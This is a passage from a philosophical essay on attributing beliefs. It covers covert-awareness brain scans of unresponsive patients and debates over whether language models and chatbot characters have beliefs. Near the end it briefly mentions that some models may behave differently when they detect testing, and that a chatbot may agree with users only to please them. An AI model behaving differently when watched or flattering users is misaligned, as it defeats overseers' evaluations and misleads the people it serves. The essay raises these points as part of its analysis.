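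The experiments don't settle the question about time either. Suppose a real walker goes round the wall and eventually reaches A, and viewers who have seen the whole film say she was already heading for A at the seventh step. As with the woman in the photograph, they could give the same ratings whether what she did next was part of what made A her goal or only evidence that it was. We could also ask them about a walker who dropped dead at the seventh step. If they said she had been heading for A, we would learn that people are willing to attribute a goal to someone who never took another step, but a philosopher who thought they were mistaken would still have to argue for that view.

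## Clinical tests of patients who cannot respond

Some people with severe brain injuries give an interpreter far less evidence than a walker who drops dead after six steps. They open their eyes, sleep and wake, and may startle at a noise, but they never do anything that an observer could confidently call deliberate. Doctors call this the vegetative state. Researchers have studied these patients more closely than any other system that provides so little data, because doctors and families have to make decisions about their care, and because a scanner can detect brain activity that never leads to a movement.

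One such patient was a woman who had survived a car crash in 2005. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Detect Covert Awareness*, describe a test that they gave her about half a year later and first reported in 2006. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in the brain's blood supply, which lag a few seconds behind the activity of nerve cells. The test went as follows:

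1. Before the scan, the researchers explained two tasks. On hearing "imagine playing tennis", the woman was to picture a vigorous game and swing at the ball with forehand and backhand. On hearing "imagine visiting the rooms in your home", she was to picture herself moving slowly from room to room and looking at the furniture.
2. In the scanner, they gave her one of these instructions, left her to it for 30 seconds, and then told her to rest.
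3. They compared her brain activity during each task with her activity at rest.
4. They compared her results with those of healthy volunteers who had done the same tasks.

Owen and colleagues chose these tasks because they produce different patterns of brain activity on a scan. In 34 healthy volunteers, imagining tennis activated the supplementary motor area, which is involved in real and imagined movements. Imagining a walk through the house activated regions that people use to navigate. The woman's activity was statistically indistinguishable from the volunteers' on both tasks. The researchers concluded that she had understood the tasks and that her decision to cooperate was "a clear act of intention".

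Kurt's interpreter could record only what she saw and heard, so she would have had nothing to write in her diary about this woman. Owen and colleagues treated the brain activity as a substitute for behaviour, much as doctors treat a blink as an answer when a patient can only blink.

### Why the activity had to last

The instruction "imagine playing tennis" ends with the word "tennis", and words can set off brain activity even in unconscious people. Greenberg (2007) asked in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* whether the woman's brain had simply reacted to the last word she heard. He suggested trying a sentence that wasn't an instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis". Researchers could also ask her to imagine visiting the rooms in her home after playing tennis. Her brain should then show the pattern for the house if she understood, or the pattern for tennis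 if she was only reacting to the last word.

Owen and colleagues replied that automatic reactions to words usually last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words. The woman's brain activity occurred in the regions for the imagined tasks and lasted the full 30 seconds, until she was told to rest. They had also played healthy volunteers the sentence "The man enjoyed playing tennis", which produced no sustained activity in these regions. This is good evidence about healthy brains, but a damaged brain might react to it differently.

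The reply depends on duration and repetition. A single image from the tenth second of a tennis block would fit a deliberate effort to imagine tennis, a reaction to the word or a stray memory of a match. It also wouldn't show that the region was unusually active, since the researchers needed periods of rest for comparison. But if the woman had fallen asleep four seconds into every block, she would still have begun to do what they asked, and the test would not have detected it. The researchers needed 30-second blocks to detect an intention, but nothing in the experiment implies that having one takes that long.

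Nachev and Husain (2007), in their own *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, argued that the blood signal changes too slowly for its duration to rule out an automatic response. They would have preferred to compare "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis", which contains the same key words. They also pointed out that the test gave the woman no way to refuse. If her brain had shown no response, the researchers would have concluded that she was unaware, rather than that she had decided not to cooperate.

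Three years later, Nachev developed these criticisms with the philosopher Peter Hacker in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state* (Nachev and Hacker, 2010). They describe an imaginary patient who would pass the test however long the blocks lasted, because she can only repeat the activity an instruction sets off until another instruction arrives. They call her an "asymptotic perseverator" and compare her to a keyboard with sticky keys. She would still have to distinguish the instructions and respond to each with the right activity, which is more than a keyboard can do and seems to require some grasp of the words. But she couldn't refuse an instruction, so Nachev and Hacker would not credit her with an intention. They suggest asking patients to choose between several tasks, and to perform a task on some occasions and refrain on others.

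### How many patients follow commands

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest study of this kind, which combined results from six centres in several countries. It included 353 adults with brain injuries, half of whom had been injured at least eight months before the assessment. Staff first asked each patient at the bedside to follow simple commands. Within a week, the patients also took a test using fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. In a typical test, a patient was told to imagine opening and closing a hand, and 15 to 30 seconds later was told to stop (Harvard Gazette, *Study detects 'hidden consciousness' in brain injury patients*, 2024). Patients passed only if their brains responded repeatedly over several minutes.

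Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) passed. Doctors call the condition of these 60 patients cognitive motor dissociation. Some of the 241 were minimally conscious rather than in a coma or a vegetative state. They might follow a moving object with their eyes, for instance, but did nothing on request. About 32% of the minimally conscious group passed, compared with 20% of the others. The share who passed also varied between centres, from 2% to 45%, perhaps because the centres used different tests and recruited different patients.

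Among patients who hadn't followed commands at the bedside, 46% of those who took both fMRI and EEG tests passed at least one, compared with 18% of those who took only fMRI and 13% of those who took only EEG. A second test gives patients who can follow commands another chance to show it, but it also makes it more likely that a patient who can't will pass by luck.

Chance affects the results of some EEG tests. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) applied ten published methods to recordings of patients who had been given no command, so every positive result was false. Seven methods each gave false positives for at most 7% of patients in the main group. The other three gave them for 14% to 23% of that group, and for 12% to 27% of people in a coma after cardiac arrest.

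Repeating a test can make this problem worse. With one of the three methods, 14% of patients passed on a single run, but 63% passed at least one run out of seven. If each patient had an independent 14% chance of passing each run, about 65% would pass at least once. Repetition strengthened the tennis test because the activity had to return each time the instruction did, but it weakens a test that counts one success as a pass and ignores the failures.

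Bodien and colleagues list one of the error-prone methods, from 2011, among those their centres had tested on healthy people, so some of their 60 patients may have passed by mistake. Gorenshtein and colleagues also found a way to correct this method. The corrected version was wrong about fewer than 1% of new patients and still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. But it rarely distinguished imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right, so a positive result may show that a patient was doing some task without showing which one.

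Newer studies find covert responses at similar rates. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025) used light to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface and found activity in response to commands in 8 of 23 unresponsive patients. In a Columbia University study from October 2026, patients heard tones while an EEG recorded their brain activity. They could speed the tones up by trying to open and close the right hand, and slow them down by no longer trying. According to Arab 48's *بدون جراحة* (2026), 13 of 41 unresponsive patients controlled the tones this way, including all 8 who had passed a separate test of covert command-following.

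The Columbia task comes closer to what Nachev and Hacker wanted, because a patient has to make an effort at some times and withhold it at others, though the experimenters still choose when. Four of the 13 patients who controlled the tones regained consciousness before they left hospital, compared with one of the other 28. This suggests that the test detects something important about the brain, but Nachev and Hacker had warned that a sign of future recovery need not be a sign of present understanding. Jan Claassen, who led the study, calls the device "only a first step" in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026).

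### From commands to beliefs and wishes

Imagining tennis on request reveals very little about what else a patient thinks. Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) tried to learn more in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*. They gave the tennis and house tasks to 54 patients, and five responded. They then asked one of these patients, with whom nobody could communicate at the bedside, six yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He was to answer by imagining one of the tasks for "yes" and the other for "no".

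The patient's brain activity matched the correct answer to five of the six questions. On the sixth, the scan showed almost no activity in the relevant regions. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting five answers right in a row. The cue to respond was always the word "answer", so an automatic reaction to "tennis" can't explain why the activity differed between yes and no.

Nachev and Hacker discuss a patient who answers six questions of this sort correctly. They say this is evidence only of the minimal powers needed to answer them, since it would be easy to write a computer program that did the same. They propose a "reverse Turing test", in which we credit a patient with a mental power only when no simple program could explain what she communicates. The comparison doesn't quite fit Monti's patient, because a programmer would have to give the program the father's name, whereas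 nobody had prepared the patient's brain for the test. He presumably answered correctly because he had learned the name and still remembered it.

Even so, holism makes it hard to attribute just one belief. An interpreter who concludes that he believes his father's name is Alexander has to assume that he knows what a father is. She could ask whether his father is older than he is, or whether the two have met. Each answer would take several minutes in a scanner, whereas people settle such things in ordinary conversation without noticing.

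A patient's wishes are even harder to establish. The researchers knew the patient's father's name, so they could recognise a wrong answer. But if they had asked whether he wanted the radio on and he had answered "no", he might have wanted silence, misheard the question or mixed up the code. Nachev and Hacker point out that when a code is someone's only means of expression, nobody can check whether an error lies in the message or in the coding. Kurt's interpreter could assume that Kurt was mostly right about the weather, but doctors can't assume that a patient is right about whether he wants the radio on, because that is what they are trying to find out. They would have to ask again, sometimes with the question reversed, and see whether his answers were consistent.

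Longer messages are better evidence than additional yes-or-no answers. A run of ten such answers has only 1,024 possible forms, so chance will sometimes produce a sensible one. There are about 141 trillion possible ten-letter sequences, so a patient who spells out a ten-letter word has almost certainly done so on purpose. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking after a stroke paralysed him. Nachev and Hacker say they would be just as sure of his mental powers if he had used brain signals instead.

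Their more basic objection is to the inference from brain activity to thought. People who imagine tennis show a certain brain activity, but that doesn't mean everyone who shows it is imagining tennis. The supplementary motor area also becomes active when people refrain from moving or watch others move. Damage to one side of the brain can leave people unable to see an object on one side when there is another on the opposite side, yet the unseen object still produces strong activity in the visual areas. A researcher who had only the scans would wrongly conclude that these patients had seen it.

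Owen and colleagues could answer that they never claimed certainty from logic alone, and that conscious cooperation is the simplest explanation of what they observed. We similarly infer rain from wet grass, although incontinent cows could also have wet it. Nachev and Hacker, who give this example, reply that we know how often rain and cows each wet the grass. Nobody knows how often a severely damaged brain produces the tennis pattern without any thought of tennis, and studying healthy people cannot tell us.

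This seems too pessimistic. Patients with lesser injuries can tell researchers what they were doing during a scan, and Gorenshtein and colleagues used recordings of people who had had strokes to check how often a test was right. These people resemble unresponsive patients more than healthy volunteers do, though they still differ considerably. Nachev and Hacker are more convincing about how much the tests show. Passing one makes it likely that a patient understood a few words and acted on them, and a handful of correct answers makes it likely that he remembers certain facts. Neither shows what he hopes for or whether he wants his treatment to continue.

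### When the test finds nothing

Healthy people sometimes fail these tests even when they are awake and trying their best. The centres in Bodien's study tested their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, and 70% to 100% passed. In the near-infrared study, one of 19 healthy volunteers showed no response. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* (2025) describes a device that lets people answer yes or no by paying attention to one of two streams of words. It worked for 17 of 18 healthy volunteers, but for none of three patients with locked-in syndrome from a brainstem injury. People with this syndrome are conscious but can move little except their eyes.

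Failing a brain test can be weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. In Bodien's study, 112 patients did follow commands at the bedside, but only 43 of them (38%) passed a brain test. Suppose that unresponsive patients who can follow commands fail as often as these patients did, and that patients who can't follow commands never pass. A doctor who thought there was a 50% chance that a patient could follow commands should then lower her estimate only to about 38% after a failed test.

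A patient may fail to follow a command because she is asleep, can't hear it or forgets it halfway through. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) notes that a problem at any step between hearing and moving can cause this failure. Someone who has lost her language might still want the light out of her eyes, although she will never respond to an instruction.

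A patient's failure to respond is therefore poor evidence that the patient has no mind, and Nachev and Hacker agree. They say that unless the damage is extremely severe, an unresponsive patient may always have powers that current methods can't reveal. They object to people treating this possibility as a finding. They write that for every family given hope by a scan, another has to live with having agreed to end treatment for someone who may have been "more alive than it seemed".

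### The locked-in cosmologist

Cameron imagines a cosmologist who has lost all voluntary muscle control. She spends her days working out whether the universe will keep expanding or end in a big crunch. Her doctors believe she is in a coma, so nobody tries to interpret her. The example seems to count against interpretationism, because we are sure that such people can think, and we are sure because of what goes on in their brains.

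Cameron instead takes the brain activity as a sign that the cosmologist's thoughts would show in some suitable situations. Doctors might scan the cosmologist, correct their diagnosis and give her an implant to move a cursor on a screen. She could then tell them about the big crunch. It doesn't matter that only specialists could arrange this, because once the implant worked, anyone could talk to her, just as we talk to one another without knowing how vocal cords work.

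One might object that an implant changes the cosmologist too much, just as a perfect memory would change Cameron's sleeper too much. Cameron suggests that the implant restores an ability, whereas the perfect memory adds a superhuman one. The implant also affects how the cosmologist expresses her thoughts, not which thoughts she can have. This second answer relies on the idea of a mental ability, so someone who hopes to define thought through interpretation can't use it.

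Nachev and Hacker would not deny that the cosmologist is possible. They themselves describe a similar person, who is outwardly indistinguishable from someone whose brain is dead but might understand everything around her. They disagree with Cameron mainly because they ask what an observer is entitled to say, while Cameron asks what makes it true that someone is thinking. If the cosmologist and the patient with the sticky keys were both scanned, both might imagine tennis for 30 seconds and stop when told. With implants, only the cosmologist would start to discuss the universe. That difference between them exists before either has an implant, although a real interpreter might need months of slow conversation to establish it.

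The cosmologist once spoke, taught and argued, so her case can't show whether a thinker needs a past in which other people understood her. Cameron mentions a harder case, of someone who has always been both aware and paralysed. An implant could give this person an ability that is normal for human beings, but it couldn't restore one she never had. She would have seen and heard the world around her, but nobody would ever have interpreted anything she did. If Davidson was right that other people must interpret a thinker at some time in her life, she might have no thoughts until the implant began to work. On that view, if she then reported that she had been listening for years, her report would have to be false.

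## Studies of belief and desire in language models

The paralysed patient gave interpreters no behaviour to interpret before she had her implant. Language models can produce as much text as interpreters want, but people disagree about whether it expresses anyone's beliefs.

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the program again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

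### A new name for Robespierre

We might explain all this text without attributing beliefs by treating the model as a kind of library. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology, like the printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the limits of this idea. They argue that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning in much the way a photocopy does. A photocopied page refers to Shakespeare because the author of the original did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. Similarly, a model's words come from the human texts it was trained on, and the training makes it reliably combine them into sentences that people can understand.

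Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and tell them some facts. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had called him that before, it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, so the things it names are new too.

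Perhaps somebody else's intentions gave the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- **Raters**, who score a model's replies during training. Models that never had this training could probably do the task too.
- **Makers.** If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful names.
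- **Users.** A program that generates random requests could have produced this one by chance.
- **Readers**, whom they find the most promising. But a reader can also understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand, and that sentence means nothing.

If the model itself intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, that would solve the puzzle, because people introduce names that way. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but they think models can't plausibly have them, so they conclude that the text means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald accept that someone could deny that the new names refer. They claim only that the example provides some evidence that the model has attitudes.

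They think interpretationists have a more direct reason to attribute attitudes. On their account, a good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover many circumstances and are easy to work out. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain this from the training text and billions of calculations, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do. This explanation still works if the model makes some mistakes. If it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. If it contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

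So a real interpreter has to keep reading. She can't learn anything from the name "Marion Starlight" until she reaches the pamphlet and the execution, and she can't check a belief about Lu without asking more questions. But the model may still have had someone in mind when it produced the name.

### Little behaviour, complete access

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. Interpretationists start from a system's actions. A system that only produces text shouldn't be ruled out for seeming not to act, since we wouldn't deny beliefs to a person who spent her whole life sending messages. Some models now do much more than produce text. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools, divide a job into parts, write the code, run tests and try again when a test fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it.

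*AI Wellbeing* concludes that every viable version of interpretationism implies that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is still open for coding agents, because the agents' goals come from users, training may produce a patchwork of habits rather than a coherent set of desires, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Keeping notes between sessions would partly solve the memory problem.

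They consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any single goal. One reply is that each session produces a different agent. On this view, if someone asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, so an interpreter can't use Monday's poem as evidence of what it wants. If a user asks one question and closes the window, the agent she spoke to is a data-scant system, even if the same model is producing a lot of text for other people.

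Another reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. We can then learn something about Tuesday's player from Monday's poem, because writing and playing would both be ways of pleasing someone. The two replies draw on the same transcripts but differ on how many minds produced them.

Representationalists can draw on a different kind of evidence, because they hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and has the right effects on the rest of the system. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a smaller program that used the model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text) to predict whether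 each square was black, white or empty. Its predictions were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model had apparently constructed something like a map of the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that representationalists have the easier task. They say that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for people, but that we have "perfect internal access" to the models. Models produce a lot of text, but it comes from many separate sessions, whereas we have watched each human friend do many kinds of things for years. However, a researcher can read every number in a model without knowing what any of them represents. A doctor scanning an unresponsive patient has the same difficulty, with a much less detailed image.

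Chalmers recommends using both kinds of evidence. One challenge he sets researchers is to record a system's attitudes over time, which he calls thought logging.

### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests quasi-interpretivism as a way to study language models without first settling whether they have minds. A system has a quasi-belief that Paris is the capital of France if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this, and quasi-desires work in the same way. He leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief.

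Pure interpretationists will say that a chatbot's quasi-belief is a belief, since on their view being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it. Someone who thinks that belief also requires consciousness, or a certain kind of past, can agree that the chatbot has the quasi-belief but deny that it has the belief. The standard for quasi-belief is low, and Dennett's thermostat may well meet it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

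Quasi-interpretivism doesn't settle the questions about time either, because an interpreter has to decide which pieces of behaviour belong to the same quasi-believer before she can look for a pattern in them.

### Steps, threads and models

With Kurt, nobody had to ask whether the man who said "Es regnet" on Saturday was the man who fetched an umbrella on Tuesday. With a chatbot there are several candidates for what we are interpreting:

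| Candidate | How long it lasts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One computing step | A fraction of a second, long enough for one token | Produces almost no behaviour |
| The hardware | Until someone switches it off | Serves many users at once, and may handle only part of a conversation |
| The conversation thread | From the first message to the last | May be only a written record |
| The character the user seems to meet | As long as its traits and memories stay connected | May exist only in the user's imagination |
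| The model | As long as anyone uses its weights | Seems to want different things in different conversations |

Chalmers argues that we talk to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. In a talk of the same title in May 2026, he compared this with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their work memories from their home memories. One body then seems to house two people. Similarly, one model can support millions of threads with separate memories.

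The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to be an interlocutor. In a 2025 paper, *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, he points out that three successive messages may go to data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Only the text of the conversation so far connects these events. He calls the impression that someone is there throughout the conversation the "persisting interlocutor illusion", and compares it with the way people see characters when they watch Heider and Simmel's moving triangles.

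*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports a reply from Chalmers. Amazon's website also runs on many machines, but nobody thinks that a customer's shopping cart is unreal or is replaced whenever a different machine takes over. This shows that a virtual thing can outlast the machines that run it. But a cart only has to keep a list of its contents, and Birch already accepts that the text of the conversation survives. He doubts that text is enough to connect one mental state with the next. A departing doctor's notes, for example, don't make the successor who reads them the same person.

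Birch allows that a model might have mental states during single steps, but he thinks any such states may not last beyond one step. Most critics of snapshots have a different worry about time, which is that one moment is too short for a mind.

### Characters as patterns

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue on interpretationist grounds that a character's mind is a pattern in the conversation between the model and the user. They reject Birch's assumption that it would have to be inside the model. They follow Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. On their view, a character has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict the conversation.

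They know that this standard might count too many things as minds. Roberta and Callum are playing the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard. We can predict the game quite well from what the queen wants, but it doesn't follow that there are four minds at the table. We can predict it equally well from what Roberta and Callum want, including their wish to keep the game going. This explanation needs only two minds, and it still works when Callum steps out of character to object to something the queen says.

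A chatbot's character might similarly be a role played by either the model or the user. Keeling and Street reject the idea that the model plays it, because the model doesn't seem to have a coherent psychology of its own. They cite evidence that, outside its usual dialogues, the model may produce output that makes no sense as anyone's behaviour.

They test the second possibility with Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, and each separately predicted what Wilson would do next from its moods, they would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball did would prove either of them wrong. But two users who predict that a chatbot will refuse a request can see whether it does, and correct their ideas about it in the same way.

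This is a good reason to think the user isn't just imagining the pattern. It is weaker evidence of a mind, because two people can also correct their predictions about a chess program or the weather. Keeling and Street rely on the further claim that psychological explanations predict the conversation better than simpler ones do. They accept that this isn't always so. If a user types "You are a pirate" and the model produces stock pirate phrases, we can explain that without attributing a mind to the pirate.

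On their account, it doesn't matter if several machines produce the character. If a user scolds the character for being condescending, and it later apologises more readily for the same fault, the scolding has affected the apology in the way continuity requires. They answer Birch's doctor example by supposing that the successor has exactly the first doctor's memories and dispositions, as two running copies of a model would share theirs. A character can also stay the same character through gradual change during a conversation, though a sudden change may replace it with another.

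Keeling and Street make a stronger claim about time when they discuss characters that a model could produce but never has. They call these merely potential minds, and say a character becomes actual only when it displays its dispositions in a conversation. This seems to conflict with the idea that a belief, like the fragility of a glass, need never be displayed. But if undisplayed dispositions were enough, the countless characters a model can produce, many of whom would contradict one another, would all exist as believers before any conversation began.

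A less demanding approach may avoid this. Once a conversation is under way, the weights and the text so far largely determine how the model would respond to anything the user might say next. We could attribute beliefs to the character based on these dispositions, without waiting for it to display each one.

The text so far also contains a record of the past, and a user can forge it. Suppose she writes both sides of a long conversation herself, including the scolding and the apology, and gives it to the model as if it had really taken place. The model will continue just as it would have after a real conversation with the same words. The new character resembles Swampman, because it has the dispositions of a character with a past it never had. On Keeling and Street's view, its apparent memory of the scolding doesn't connect it to any earlier mental state of its own. Nobody could discover this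 by talking to it. (It is less isolated than Swampman, since the model's training still connects its words with the people who used them.)

### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes, which researchers may hope will reveal more than conversation can, leave out something essential to attributing beliefs.

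To look for beliefs with a probe, researchers give a model true sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and false ones such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They record the activations from one layer of the model and train the probe to predict, from these activations alone, whether each sentence is true. If the probe can then sort new sentences correctly, the model seems to keep track of which sentences are true, and the states that do this are candidates for beliefs.

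Friedman and Duede take four standards for counting a model's internal state as a belief from Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein. The state should usually be accurate, be consistent with the model's other states, work across different subjects and help produce the model's behavior. The evidence so far is mixed. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed when researchers added the word "not". Later probes did better, but a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting something that usually goes with it, such as what most experts believe.

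Their main objection would apply even to a very accurate probe. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent, and draw conclusions from this in her speech, without believing it. If a user asks a chatbot to assume that his car battery is flat, it may likewise reason from that assumption for a page. An acceptance can meet many of the standards for a belief, and a probe could easily give the same reading for both.

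According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, from acceptances, which change with what is at stake. To find out which the barrister has, we would have to see what she does outside the courtroom or after new evidence arrives. Some philosophers think that people's beliefs also vary with context, in which case an interpreter needs to observe even more situations.

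This extends the problem of the photograph to readings taken inside a system. But it concerns what researchers can learn from a probe, which picks up only a small part of the model's state. Midway through her speech, the barrister may already be disposed to refuse the bet. If so, her complete momentary state distinguishes acceptance from belief, even though the probe does not.

Friedman and Duede recommend studying models in many different conversations. Researchers can vary the training and standing instructions, the wording of requests, the tools available and the amount of earlier text. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues in which models answered questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then had to choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the issue, faced attempts to persuade them, or read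 about it. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models' stated beliefs had changed significantly, and their choices had changed too.

These changes could be new beliefs, or the models could have accepted the other side's assumptions for the rest of the conversation. Giving the models a different task with higher stakes might help show which. Friedman and Duede don't need to decide, because they think we can learn how far to trust a model without knowing whether it has beliefs. They also warn that a model's behavior in one context may not carry over to another, and that some models may behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

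They don't think researchers should stop looking inside language models. They compare the problem with research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists had been stimulating the whole fish at once, but when they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey disturbs only a small part of the field. This led them to a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

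### What internal structure could settle

Representationalists can reply that researchers sometimes cannot choose between two interpretations from behaviour alone, however many contexts they try. Ann and Dora would make all the same choices, although Ann thinks rain is more likely and Dora cares more about what happens when it rains. In two programs that choose as Ann and Dora do, researchers might find one internal quantity that changes only with evidence about the weather, and another that changes only with how bad it is to get wet. If altering each quantity had the expected effect on the program's choices, the researchers would have a reason to prefer one interpretation, which behaviour alone could not give them.

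Lewis's interpreter could use this evidence, but Davidson's could not, because she is restricted to what she can see from outside. The reply therefore challenges the versions of interpretationism that impose this restriction, not interpretationism as a whole.

The evidence inside a model also needs interpreting. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Iwan Williams on whether models have intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find internal features that represent a possible last word well before the model reaches it. In similar cases, such features concern text at least ten tokens ahead, so the model seems to be aiming at something it hasn't yet written. But a rival word may also continue to influence the line. A model heading for "hat" may write a line that would also lead naturally to "cat".

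Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to "hat" the way a person is committed to an intention. Friedman and Duede answer that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves them a good alternative. Both descriptions fit the same internal features. It would help to know what the model would do if something ruled out "hat" halfway through the line.

### Starting again from the same point

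With a person, that kind of question usually has no observable answer, because an interpreter can't find out what the walker would have said to a hunter and then send him back to meet a botanist instead. With a language model, she can often make this comparison by saving the text of a conversation at some point, continuing it one way, and then returning to the saved text and continuing it another way. If the weights and settings are the same, each continuation begins from the same state, apart from small differences in how machines do the arithmetic.

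An interpreter can run a chatbot repeatedly from the same starting point, which would solve several of the problems described earlier. Cyril's interpreter couldn't tell whether his third choice was inconsistent with the first two or whether he had changed his mind. If Cyril were a chatbot, she could offer him each choice in a separate run, so that no choice came after another. The man who dreamed of an aquarium forgot the shouting while he described the fish. If he were a chatbot, his interpreter could ask about the fish in one run and the shouting in another.

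A researcher could also distinguish belief from acceptance by starting several runs from one saved point in a conversation. She could raise the stakes in one run, offer contrary evidence in a second and change the subject in a third. If she made all three changes in a single conversation, she couldn't be sure which one caused the result.

Each run is still only a small sample of what the model might do. Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the interpreter has to repeat each question. If a model answers "yes" in 70 of 100 runs and "no" in 30, it may be 70% confident, it may have no settled opinion, or the question may be ambiguous and the answers may reflect two readings of it. Davidson and Marschak had the same problem with people who gave different answers to the same offer. The interpreter can ask follow-up questions in further runs, but there are too many possible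 conversations to try them all.

If a coding agent has sent an email, restoring the agent's text doesn't unsend the email, so a researcher rerunning the agent would also need to restore a copy of its surroundings. A new question still gives the model new information, just as a change in Karl's options told him something about the other cyclist.

Reruns take time, but they are all evidence about a single starting state. They don't settle whether that state is enough for belief, because someone who thinks beliefs need a past, or that a character's mind has to show itself, can accept every result.

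### Imitation

Birch raises a further objection that more runs may not resolve. Developers train models on an enormous amount of text by people who describe what they think, want and feel. A model could produce the usual signs of a mind because they are common in that text. He warns that millions of users may soon attribute human-like minds to chatbots because of "mimicry and role play".

In the example of the woman walking to the station, each step was four times as likely if the station was her goal, so a few steps were strong evidence. But if a system that has a mind and one that only imitates having one are equally likely to produce a certain reply, seeing that reply doesn't change the odds that we are watching the one with a mind, and neither does seeing a thousand such replies. Watching for longer helps only if the two systems would eventually behave differently.

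This is a serious difficulty for consciousness, Birch's main concern, because a system might talk exactly like a conscious being without being one. It is harder to say how talking exactly like a believer would differ from being one. Pure interpretationists count even Block's machine as a believer, so for them something is a mere imitation of belief only if it breaks down somewhere. Lederman and Mahowald mention ELIZA, an early chatbot that might fool somebody for an hour. It produced its replies by following simple rules, which explain its mistakes better than any beliefs would.

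Interpretationists still need to know whose beliefs the text expresses. When an actor playing Hamlet says that his father is dead, we can predict his next line from what Hamlet believes, but the actor may believe that his own father is alive. We would learn more about the actor's beliefs from what he says when a fire alarm goes off than from the rest of the play. A chatbot that agrees with a user about politics might similarly be expressing a belief or only trying to please her. Researchers could have users with opposite opinions show the chatbot the same evidence, and see whether its answers follow the evidence or the user's opinion.

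Such a test could show that a character's apparent opinions are a performance, but might not reveal anything about the performer. Birch leaves open the possibility of a conscious actor behind all the characters, perhaps with brief flickers of experience during single steps. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes his suggestion that ten such hidden actors might produce one user's "friend" and millions of other characters at the same time. If these actors existed, nearly everything a user read would express the character's attitudes rather than theirs. An interpreter could then study years of conversation and still know almost nothing about what the actors believed or wanted.
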